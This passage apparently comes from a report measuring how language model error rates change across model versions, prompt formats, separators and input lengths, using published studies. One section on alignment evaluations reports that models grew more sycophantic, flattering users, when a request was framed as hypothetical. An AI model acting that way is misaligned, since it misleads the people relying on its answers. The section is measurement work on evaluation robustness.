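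The objection matters less to a risk analyst, though, than it did in the public argument about whether GPT-4 had got worse. A condition multiplier describes behaviour under a given prompt, and both sides agree that this behaviour changed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that such drift can break products built on these models, and that knowing the capability is still there is little comfort to users.

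They also pointed out that the study's programming test scored format rather than correctness. OpenAI's June models had begun to wrap their code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running as submitted. The share of GPT-4's 50 answers that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The revised study also scores the answers after removing the extra text, and by that measure GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70%. Leaving the extra text in therefore made no difference to GPT-4's error rate in March (48% either way) but tripled it in June, from 30% to 90%.

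Some variation is random. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on the same opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did. Between the two versions, 27% changed. Hidden updates are also still a problem for anyone who uses a general model name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 through the same model name twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

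### Moving a product to a newer model

Companies meet this problem when a developer withdraws a model. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe moving Tursio, their company's enterprise search product, off GPT-4-32k. Tursio calls a language model 33 times on average to turn a user's question into a database query. With the old prompts, it passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. After the team rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1, it passed 100% again.

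The failures all arose because the old prompts were short and left a lot for the model to infer. GPT-4-32k had inferred, for example, that a question about a trend "over time" needs its results in date order. GPT-4.1 often left the ordering out unless the prompt specified it. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers implicit rules less strongly. Rewriting the prompts lengthened them from a few lines to a page.

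The 98% figure is weak evidence of how well prompts carry over between models in general. The team had adjusted the old prompts until every test passed on GPT-4-32k, so a different model could only do as well or worse. Because the baseline has zero errors, a single failed test also makes the multiplier infinite. The team reports no results for the new prompts on GPT-4-32k, so the page-long version may suit only GPT-4.1, or it may be a better prompt for both models.

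A similar migration went more smoothly at Verint, which makes customer-service software. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Verint had developed a question-answering prompt on Claude 3 Haiku and used it for about 5.3 million chats a month. With the same prompt, Claude 4.5 Haiku's share of correct answers was an estimated 12.8 percentage points higher than the old model's on the company's own test set and 8.2 points higher on a public one. The team then tried five rewritten prompts on another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Two written by an automatic optimiser did better than the original on the company's questions, partly by declining to answer more often, but not on the public set. None of the five was clearly better than the original on both sets, and the team concluded that the original "generalizes surprisingly well across models".

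Casey and colleagues had already excluded two models that couldn't keep to the required output format, so the remaining models were a favourable sample. The gain on Claude 4.5 Haiku is also a gain in baseline accuracy. Determining whether any multiplier held would require testing a second prompt on both Haiku models.

There is some evidence that a prompt's advantage can carry over to a new model. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), prompts that an optimiser had tuned on GPT-3.5-turbo still beat the default prompts when moved unchanged to GPT-4o, though by a small margin of 1.3% to 3.3%. Further tuning on GPT-4o often removed the gain, because early corrections overwrote useful instructions.

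### Fixed prompts on the releases of 2024 to 2026

Tests on models newer than GPT-3.5 only partly support the idea that stronger models are less sensitive to prompt wording.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a strict prompt for school maths problems that told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to avoid outside common sense. Compared with the bare question, it cut the errors on 100 problems from 14 to 7 on GPT-4o mini and from 12 to 3 on GPT-4o. On GPT-5, the strict prompt and the bare question each led to 79 errors on 1,317 problems, while a plain request to reason step by step led to 48. Khan attributes the strict prompt's failure to help GPT-5 to over-literal reading. In one answer, for instance, GPT-5 did not accept that "the same price" meant the same price per cup. The evidence is thin because Khan asked each question once,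 the error counts for the older models are tiny, and the GPT-5 version he names carries a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, come closer to explaining the failures at Tursio. They listed 20 requirements for each of three writing tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that stated only ten of them. They ran the prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. In 22.9% of cases, the newer version met a requirement less often than the older one. The drop exceeded 20 percentage points for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for the stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Prompts that rely on a model's defaults are therefore risky to carry over, because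 developers change the defaults.

The most extensive recent test, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026), had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. It kept two prompts fixed across model versions. UMBRELA gives some guidance on relevance and then asks directly for the grade. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions about the query and derives the grade from those ratings. The figures below are EXAM's error rates divided by UMBRELA's on the 2019 queries, counting any grade that differs from the human one as an error. Each model family's versions are listed in order of release.

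| Model family | Versions | EXAM errors divided by UMBRELA errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 2.5, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.97, 0.86, 0.89 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2.5, 3.1, 3.5 | 1.01, 0.90, 1.03 |
| GPT mini | 4o, 4.1, 5, 5.4 | 1.38, 1.16, 0.85, 0.86 |
| GPT nano | 4.1, 5, 5.4 | 0.86, 0.95, 1.04 |
| Qwen (7–9 billion parameters) | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.82, 1.11, 1.24, 1.48, 0.68 |
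| Llama (7–8 billion parameters) | 2, 3, 3.1 | 1.18, 1.11, 1.08 |

The better prompt changed in six of the seventeen updates, or in four of seventeen on a second set of queries from 2020. Some of those changes are tiny, such as the ones in Gemini Flash Lite, and others are large. Applying the ratio of 1.16 from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 mini would have given a forecast that EXAM gets 75% of the grades wrong, but it got 55% wrong. Applying the new ratio from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 mini would have given a forecast of 55.4%, and the measured rate was 55.5%.

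Gemini Flash was steady throughout. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 within about three and a half months in 2026, and Yu and colleagues suggest that small updates within a generation change a model's judgements less than a new generation does. The GPT mini and Gemini results fit that idea, but the ratio also barely changed between Gemini 2.5 and 3.5, which are different generations. Version numbers are also only a rough guide to how much a developer has changed a model.

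Error rates of around 50% leave little room for a large multiplier, so these ratios are smaller than they might be elsewhere. The early Llama versions often failed to produce a valid EXAM score, and their figures partly reflect those failures. Random variation between runs was small, at least for Gemini Flash, where three repeat runs changed the share of exact matches by less than 0.1 points.

Individual judgements changed much more than the averages. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, 28.0% of judgements under UMBRELA went from right to wrong, compared with 11.5% under EXAM. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements. However, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on one set and from 60% to 39% on the other, so the newer model must have got at least a third of those judgements wrong. The 28.0% is more likely a share of all judgements.

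### Testing prompts again after each update

Software engineers rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to catch anything that has stopped working. Ma and colleagues propose using this practice, called regression testing, for prompts, with three adjustments.

In ordinary software, one newly failing test points to a bug, but a model update can produce too many new failures for a team to investigate each one. In the toxicity study, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong in an update, and 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy still made at least one right prediction wrong. Overall accuracy is too coarse a test because it can hide a problem in one part of the data. The proposal is to test slices, which are groups of similar items, and to raise an alarm when a slice's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were in toxic discussions.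 Severe cases made up 54% of the toxic discussions but 67% of the regressions among them, so a slice for severe toxicity would have given a warning.

Ma and colleagues also want developers to keep old prompts together with their results on each model, since a prompt that did worse than another on the last release may do better on the next. Finally, the tests have to allow for answers that vary from run to run. The researchers don't specify how, but they ask for statistical tests that don't need a huge number of repeats.

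Retesting only the items where the model seems unsure would save money but doesn't work well. Ma and colleagues ran the same input 20 times with some randomness switched on and found that, in 63.8% of the regressions, the model had given the same answer every time. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested newer methods across five updates within a family and six benchmarks, and similarly found that no single signal predicted which answers would break. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparisons between the two versions worked best for harder maths and code.

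For Tursio's procedure, Tripathi and colleagues built a set of 110 questions from production use, sorted into easy, moderate and hard. They run the set on a new model, rewrite the prompts that fail using the developer's prompting guide, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run the older regression tests. Their first migration took a couple of months, and they say the procedure cuts that to a couple of weeks. The time saved matters when a model is being withdrawn. OpenAI gave three months' notice before it shut down GPT-4.5-preview.

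Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, add a decision rule. A company writes down what the model must do, for example that 95% of its database code passes the tests and that all structured output is valid. It groups the tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause and blocks an update if any group misses its threshold. They tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks with structured output often broke. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next, which they read as a sign of an unannounced change. With only three to five runs per prompt, randomness could explain it too. They admit they set their thresholds by intuition.

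A test suite that uses one prompt gives one error rate per release, which is enough to approve or block an update. Checking whether a multiplier has held also requires running the reference prompt on the same items with both models. The toxicity study tested every prompt on every model, so anyone can calculate multipliers from its results years later. Tursio's published results don't allow that. A company that deletes its reference prompt after choosing a better one can no longer check whether the multiplier holds.

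## Prompt formats compared across model families

The tests in the previous section mostly changed the content of a prompt or the position of the instruction. A format change alters only the layout. The same instructions, examples and question can be written in plain paragraphs, Markdown (headings marked with hash signs), YAML (indented lines of labels and values) or JSON (labels and values inside quotation marks and braces). Because the task stays the same, few conditions are easier to isolate. On older models the effects of format were often large, and the same change could raise the error rate of one model and lower that of another from the same developer.

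### Four formats on four GPT models

In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tried these four formats on two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. One of their benchmarks was MMLU, about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 did best with JSON (59.7%) and worst with Markdown (50.0%). GPT-4-32k did best with Markdown (81.3%) and worst with JSON (77.8%). These are the error rates with Markdown, and the multipliers for switching to another format:

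| Model | Errors with Markdown | Plain text | YAML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 50.0% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 16k, June 2023 | 49.3% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4-32k, June 2023 | 18.7% | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 18.7% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.39 |

JSON prompts reduced GPT-3.5's errors by about a fifth but increased GPT-4 Turbo's by 39%. Applying the GPT-3.5 reduction to GPT-4 Turbo would have predicted a 15% error rate with JSON, but the measured rate was 26%. The ranking of formats is also exactly reversed between the two models, although GPT-4 Turbo's three best formats are within half a percentage point of each other, so only JSON's last place on that model means much.

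The same kind of reversal appears in a test of identifying people, organisations and places in financial documents. Switching the prompt from plain text to YAML increased errors by about 20% on both GPT-3.5 versions and reduced them by about 10% on both GPT-4 versions.

### Overlap between lists of best formats

He and colleagues also listed each model's best formats, including any format whose score did not differ significantly from the top score. They compared the lists by intersection over union, the number of formats on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the result was often below 0.2. With four formats, two lists that share any format score at least 0.25, so a value below 0.2 on a single benchmark means the two models had no best format in common.

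The overlap between the two GPT-3.5 versions was above 0.7, but this is weak evidence that a format preference survives an upgrade within a model family, because the two are nearly the same model. They have the same date and differ in how much text they accept. When they translated code from Java to C#, their scores agreed to within a few hundredths of a point in every format.

In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested many more models with much smaller format changes. They used 19 base models, which have had no training in following instructions, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models classified short texts, such as film reviews, after seeing two worked examples. Each template specified how to introduce the text ("input:" or "sentence:", for instance), how to introduce the label ("sentiment:" or "It was") and what to put between them. They ran 30 random templates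 on every model, then compared which ten worked best on each.

The overlaps Voronov and colleagues found between models' template lists should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of ten from the same 30 templates share 3.3 on average and contain 16.7 different templates between them, so the overlap is about 0.2 even when neither model has any preference. An overlap of 0.3 means only about one more shared template than expected by chance. An overlap above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates, which happens in about one in 200 pairs of random lists. They compared 171 pairs of models for each task, so chance could account for one such pair per task, and they found only a few.

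Overlap was also low within families, even though models in a family usually share an architecture and training data. Parts of templates transferred no better than whole templates. For example, "It was" was the best way to introduce the label on Llama 2 70B but one of the worst on Falcon 40B.

Rank correlations over all 30 templates were higher than the overlaps. Voronov and colleagues distrust rank correlation because two models can agree about the bad templates but disagree about the good ones. Agreement about the bad templates could still be useful to a risk analyst, since a list of formats to avoid might transfer between models better than a list of formats to use.

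Running each input through five templates and averaging the predicted probabilities raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on film reviews from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 14 points to 1. This takes five times as much computing, but it leaves the analyst with a much smaller format effect to carry over to another model.

### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the worked examples in their MMLU prompts. They tried 30 characters.

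| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Gap in points | Errors with worst divided by errors with best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | new line, 52.0% | &, 33.7% | 18.3 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | !, 60.2% | ?, 30.8% | 29.4 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | !, 65.0% | #, 41.5% | 23.5 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | !, 80.2% | ), 64.2% | 16.1 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | @, 78.6% | ?, 33.0% | 45.6 | 3.13 |

The table shows the extremes of 30 attempts, so a typical change of separator has a smaller effect. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its 33.0% with a question mark is an outlier. The effects also depend on the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gap for Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.6 points.

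The ranking of separators partly carried over from model to model. The exclamation mark was the best of 30 characters on three of the five models, each from a different developer, and the question mark was the worst on two. Su and colleagues recommend the new line and the exclamation mark for all three open families. They also found that telling the model which separator to expect usually helped, raising Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%.

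In this study, the researchers could put any of the compared models in first place by choosing the separator used in the prompt, which is a reason for some caution about model rankings. A difference in baseline error rate between two models may partly reflect how well the reference format suits each one, and every multiplier is calculated relative to that baseline.

### Formats on newer models

Format effects look smaller in tests that average over many recent models. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), ten models judged whether medical reviews follow a reporting checklist. Average accuracy was between 78.7% and 79.7% whether the checklist came as Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text. But an average over ten models can hide opposite effects on individual models.

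*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) also reports results for each model. Eleven models wrote database queries after looking up the database's structure in files written in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact format designed for language models. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across the formats, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the most accurate format was YAML for five models, Markdown for four and JSON for two.

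Models from the same family sometimes agreed on the best and worst formats. Both Claude models did best with YAML and worst with Markdown, and both Llama 4 models did best with Markdown and worst with JSON. Two models with random preferences among four formats would agree on both the best and the worst one time in twelve. The two Gemini models disagreed about the best format, as did the two GPT-5 models, but the differences between formats were small for these models. McMillan ran each query once, and each score is based on at most about 190 queries, so a gap of five points could easily be chance.

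The broadest recent experiment on format is *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026). It is a single-author preprint without peer review, though Eliav released the code and all the raw outputs. Eliav compared prompts in Markdown, plain text, flowing prose and tables on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two sizes of the open model Qwen, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, the models wrote a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. A response counts as an error if it broke at least one rule, and the figures below combine all four formats.

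| Model | Errors with 10 rules | Multiplier for 20 rules | Multiplier for 40 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 35B | 28% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 27B | 41% | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Adding rules raised the error rate of every model, but by different multiples. The multiple was largest for the model with the fewest errors at the start, partly because a high starting error rate limits how far it can multiply. For Qwen 27B, the limit is 2.4 times. With 80 rules or more, practically every response from every model broke at least one rule, whatever the format. Extra rules also make the task itself harder, so rule count is an operating condition only in a loose sense.

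Eliav compared formats by the share of individual rules that a model followed. Markdown and plain text were usually within two percentage points of each other, and on most models the better format changed with the number of rules. The clearest exception was Qwen 35B, which followed more of the rules in plain text at five of the six rule counts, including by 4.8 points with 160 rules.

With 80 rules in the prompt, the share that Gemini Flash followed was 10.7 points lower in prose and 15.0 points lower in a table than in plain text. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text results. Many of Gemini Flash's failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

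Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message. With 160 rules, this helped Claude Haiku by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B by 5.1, and hurt Gemini Flash by 8.7 and Qwen 27B by 1.8. It made no detectable difference to Sonnet 5. The change helped one Qwen model and hurt the other, so an analyst couldn't have predicted the direction of the effect from the model family.

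### The same formats with longer inputs

In the second experiment, the models answered questions about an invented world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated all the names and facts, so no model could have seen them in training. The inputs ran from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Only Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash received inputs longer than 128,000 tokens.

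Up to 64,000 tokens, every model found nearly every fact in every format. The table gives the number of wrong or missing answers out of 60 for the longer inputs where accuracy differed between formats.

| Model and input length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 11 | 37 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 11 |
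| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Plain text more than tripled Claude Haiku's errors compared with Markdown. On Sonnet 5, it tripled errors at 256,000 tokens but cut them by more than half at 512,000. If those figures are right, the measured effect of a format may not hold for a longer document, even on the same model.

Eliav pre-registered two predictions. One was that Markdown, tables and plain text would all beat prose by about the same amount. The other was that tables would stand out from the rest. Neither prediction held. Prose was best or tied for best on Claude Haiku and on Sonnet 5 at 256,000 tokens, and tables never won outright.

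The Haiku result is too large to be chance, but the smaller gaps deserve little weight. The 60 answers come from 20 questions asked three times each, so a single question can produce a three-answer gap, which is the whole difference between Gemini Flash's best and worst formats at 256,000 tokens. The write-up also has mistakes that a reviewer would probably have caught. One passage describes tables as the worst or joint-worst format for Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, where they were second best. Another gives a different version of the first prediction, that every structured format beats plain text, which also fails.

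Format is also partly confounded with length. The lengths above are nominal, and the same facts take a different number of tokens in each format. The longest input has 512,000 tokens as a table but 374,000 as plain text. Some of plain text's advantage on Sonnet 5 may therefore come from the shorter input, although a shorter input didn't help Claude Haiku.

Many of the errors on long inputs were refusals to answer. About three in four of Sonnet 5's failures with Markdown at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had insufficient information. Counting only wrong answers would give a much smaller error rate and possibly a different ranking of formats.

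Refusals rose with length on all five models. Eliav asked them to confirm false statements about the invented world, such as a wrong diameter for a star. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku declined to answer 90% of the time, Qwen 27B 36%, Sonnet 5 22%, Qwen 35B 15% and Gemini Flash 4%. At 2,000 tokens, only Sonnet 5 declined more than 4% of the time. The models agreed with the false statement at most 8.3% of the time in any combination of model, format and length. In 5,760 attempts, they never invented an answer to a question whose answer wasn't in the text. A model that refuses most questions will also refuse those, which makes this last result less impressive.

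### Rewording in alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, for example whether it lies or flatters its user. They usually word each question only one way, so their scores could depend on wording much as MMLU scores depend on a separator. There is little evidence on this yet. In a five-day training project in 2026, a small team rewrote prompts from evaluations of honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They made 26 variations, from layout changes and typing errors to changes of tone, and ran them on 14 models.

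The results mostly showed no consistent pattern. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed nearly every model's score by more than repeating the original did, but the direction varied with the model and the kind of rewording. Deeper changes didn't have larger effects than superficial ones. Only presenting a request as hypothetical had a fairly consistent effect, which was to make models more sycophantic. This effect was smaller on more capable models, though a few less capable Llama models account for much of that trend.

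The project used two or three original prompts per evaluation and ran each variation four times, which is too little data to estimate a multiplier. Its results are still a reason to be careful with a safety score based on one wording.

### Are stronger models less sensitive to format?

He et al. concluded that larger models are more robust to format changes, and newer work supports this. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within a series are less sensitive to prompt changes, and that models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than their base models. McMillan found that the gap between the best and worst format was 1.8 to 5.4 points on three leading commercial models and 9.8 to 20.1 points on five open ones.

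These comparisons use accuracy, however, which can look steadier while the error multiplier grows, as in the insurer example. He et al. measured sensitivity as the average distance of a model's four scores from their mean, divided by that mean. On MMLU this gives 0.052 for GPT-3.5 and 0.034 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the newer model looks steadier. Dividing by the mean error rate instead gives 0.065 and 0.128, which makes the newer model about twice as sensitive.

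McMillan's results change in the same way. The worst format multiplied errors by about 1.1 to 1.7 on the three leading commercial models and by about 1.2 to 1.7 on the open ones. The ratios for the strongest models are uncertain because they rest on few errors, but they give no sign that the multiplier shrinks. Users still benefit from the smaller gap in percentage points because they see fewer extra errors.

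Format effects measured in percentage points can also differ between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4-32k solved 76% with plain-text prompts and only 22% with JSON, the largest format effect in He and colleagues' study. GPT-3.5 did best with JSON on the same problems. With JSON, GPT-4-32k usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing the program. GPT-4 Turbo, released five months later, didn't do this and solved 87% with JSON. Switching from plain text to JSON multiplied the error rate by 3.3 for GPT-4-32k and by 0.8 for GPT-4 Turbo. Applying the older model's multiplier to GPT-4 Turbo would have predicted a 56% error rate with JSON, but the actual rate was 13%.

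A program can easily detect such a failure by checking whether an answer contains any code. The failure is also weak evidence of poor programming ability. If analysts count missing answers separately from wrong ones, they can see when a large multiplier comes from a quirk like this, which a developer may fix in the next release.

Su and colleagues also found that larger models were no more robust. On a test of common sense, the gap was 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29 for the 8B version. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Llama 2, where the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly from 0.133 for the smallest chat model to 0.156 for the largest.

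*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile some of these findings. Three models calculated the flows in an electricity network from differently formatted prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable, was by far the most sensitive to format, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was more than 20% off in at least nine cases out of ten with every format, so a better prompt made little difference. The explanation is that format matters most when a model can do the task but not reliably. A new release could then be more sensitive than the old one on hard tasks and less sensitive on easy ones. This is only a plausible guess, because it rests on three models and one task.

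Prompt format can change error rates by a similar factor on two models even when the worst format differs. In McMillan's test, the worst format multiplied errors by about 1.7 on both Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.5. That format was JSON on Maverick, but on Opus it was Markdown, which was the best format on Maverick.

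## Long inputs: length and the position of the task

In Eliav's experiment, the choice of format hardly mattered until the input passed 64,000 tokens. Length is also a condition in its own right. Testers who lengthen an input often also change the position of the question or the fact the model needs. An analyst needs separate multipliers for length and position, because a model can handle 64,000 tokens well when the question comes last and fail when the same question is in the middle.

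### From 2023 to Chroma's 18 models

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave six models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position in the list. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last, so a graph of accuracy against position looks like a U.

GPT-3.5-Turbo got 88.3% of the questions right when it saw only the correct passage, and 56.1% when it saw no passages. When the correct passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model did worse than with no passages. Its error rate was therefore at least 3.7 times as high as with the correct passage alone, rising from 11.7% to more than 43.9%. This increase reflects both the extra passages and the bad position.

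Even in 2023 the effect depended on the model and the task. When the models only had to look up a random code in a long list, Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when the code was in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and often did better with the middle than with the start. The advantage that the 2023 results showed for facts at the end therefore generally persisted, but the advantage for facts at the start often did not.

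Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that long inputs cause errors, but it published its code. The researchers hid one sentence in a long text and asked about it, at eight lengths and eleven positions. Every model got worse as the text grew, but position made no notable difference. In another test, models had to copy out a long row of repeated words with one odd word in it, and they placed the odd word correctly more often when it came early.

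Performance fell faster with length when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. Adding a single similar but wrong sentence also lowered performance. All 18 models did better, on average, when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences, and nobody has properly explained why.

Chroma found one case where newer models did worse than older ones from the same developer. It asked models 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens, then repeated the questions with only the 300 or so relevant tokens. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 scored below older Claude models, largely because they more often replied that the history didn't contain the answer. Wrong answers and unnecessary refusals both count as errors here, but an operator will usually notice only the refusals.

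### Length with the instructions in different places

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues at the bank NatWest, 2025) separated the effect of length from that of position more cleanly. The researchers asked six models 198 graduate-level science questions, either alone or after up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated questions and answers on subjects such as history and law. The science question always came last. The instructions for answering it came either only at the very top or both at the top and just before the question. The multipliers below compare 64,000 tokens of earlier text with none.

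| Model | Errors with no earlier text | Multiplier, instructions only at the top | Multiplier, instructions repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 63.5% | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Claude Sonnet | 58.8% | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| Gemini Flash | 52.4% | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.5% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.9% | 1.45 | 1.06 |

With the instructions repeated, 64,000 tokens of irrelevant text raised errors by less than 10% on every model, which is about the size of the random variation between runs. With the instructions only at the top, the same text raised errors by 8% to 66%, depending on the model. Model size did not predict the increase, because the larger model was less sensitive at Google and OpenAI but more sensitive at Anthropic.

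Three of the models scored below 25% with the instructions only at the top, which is worse than guessing among four options. Many of their errors were therefore probably answers in the wrong format, since the instructions specified how to reply. Baseline error rates this high also cap the multipliers at around 2.

### Length in document questions: 26 models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) has the largest set of length measurements. Roig built a database of invented facts, generated business-style documents from it with templates, and asked models questions about the documents. Because the correct answers were known in advance, a program could score every response without a human or another model as judge. Some questions asked about people or things that don't appear in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. Any specific answer to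 one of these questions is fabricated.

Of the 35 open-weight models in the study, 26 could take inputs of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one were less accurate at the longer length, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, was wrong more than 70% of the time at both lengths. The error rate rose by a median factor of about 1.9, and by about 1.2 to 2.3 for the middle half of the models. GLM 4.5 had the largest increase, a factor of 4.8. The size of the effect varied by a factor of four, even though Roig tested the models in the same way.

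Fabrication was less consistent, rising in 19 of the 26 models and falling in seven. In GLM 4.5 Air it rose from 3.4% to 12.4%, a multiplier of 3.7. In Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 41.7% to 53.9%, a larger increase in percentage points but a multiplier of only 1.3. The 3.7 is also uncertain, because GLM 4.5 Air's rate at 32,000 tokens was 3.4% on AMD processors and 5.7% on NVIDIA ones. With the NVIDIA rate, the multiplier is 2.2.

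Several developers have more than one release in the study, so it's possible to follow the multiplier within a family.

| Release | Errors at 32,000 | Errors at 128,000 | Multiplier | Fabrication at 32,000 | Fabrication at 128,000 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 4.8 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 6.7% | 14.2% | 2.1 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 2.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 13.6% | 16.8% | 1.2 | 17.6% | 10.5% | 0.6 |
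| MiniMax M2 | 4.8% | 10.7% | 2.3 | 6.7% | 8.5% | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.0% | 14.4% | 3.6 | 5.1% | 9.7% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.0% | 31.4% | 1.6 | 28.6% | 30.5% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.5% | 9.6% | 2.1 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.2% | 57.9% | 1.9 | 53.0% | 56.7% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4% | 61.6% | 1.8 | 41.7% | 53.9% | 1.3 |

Across the GLM releases, the first multiplier column falls from 4.8 to 1.2, although each release made more errors than the last at both lengths. The multiplier fell because errors on short inputs grew faster. Applying GLM 4.5's multiplier to GLM 4.6 gives a forecast of 33% errors at 128,000 tokens, more than twice the measured 14%. For MiniMax M2.1, the same method gives 9%, below the measured 14%. Only the two Llama releases, which have the same number of parameters and very similar baselines, have nearly the same multiplier for overall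 errors.

The effect also doesn't always grow smoothly with length. GLM 4.7's fabrication rate fell from 17.6% to 10.5% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then rose to 46.7% at 200,000. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at 128,000 tokens. But at 200,000, it got 62% of all questions wrong, nine times its rate at 32,000, and fabricated answers to 72% of the questions about missing facts. Both models accept 200,000-token inputs, so a team that tested them only up to 128,000 tokens would have missed these increases.

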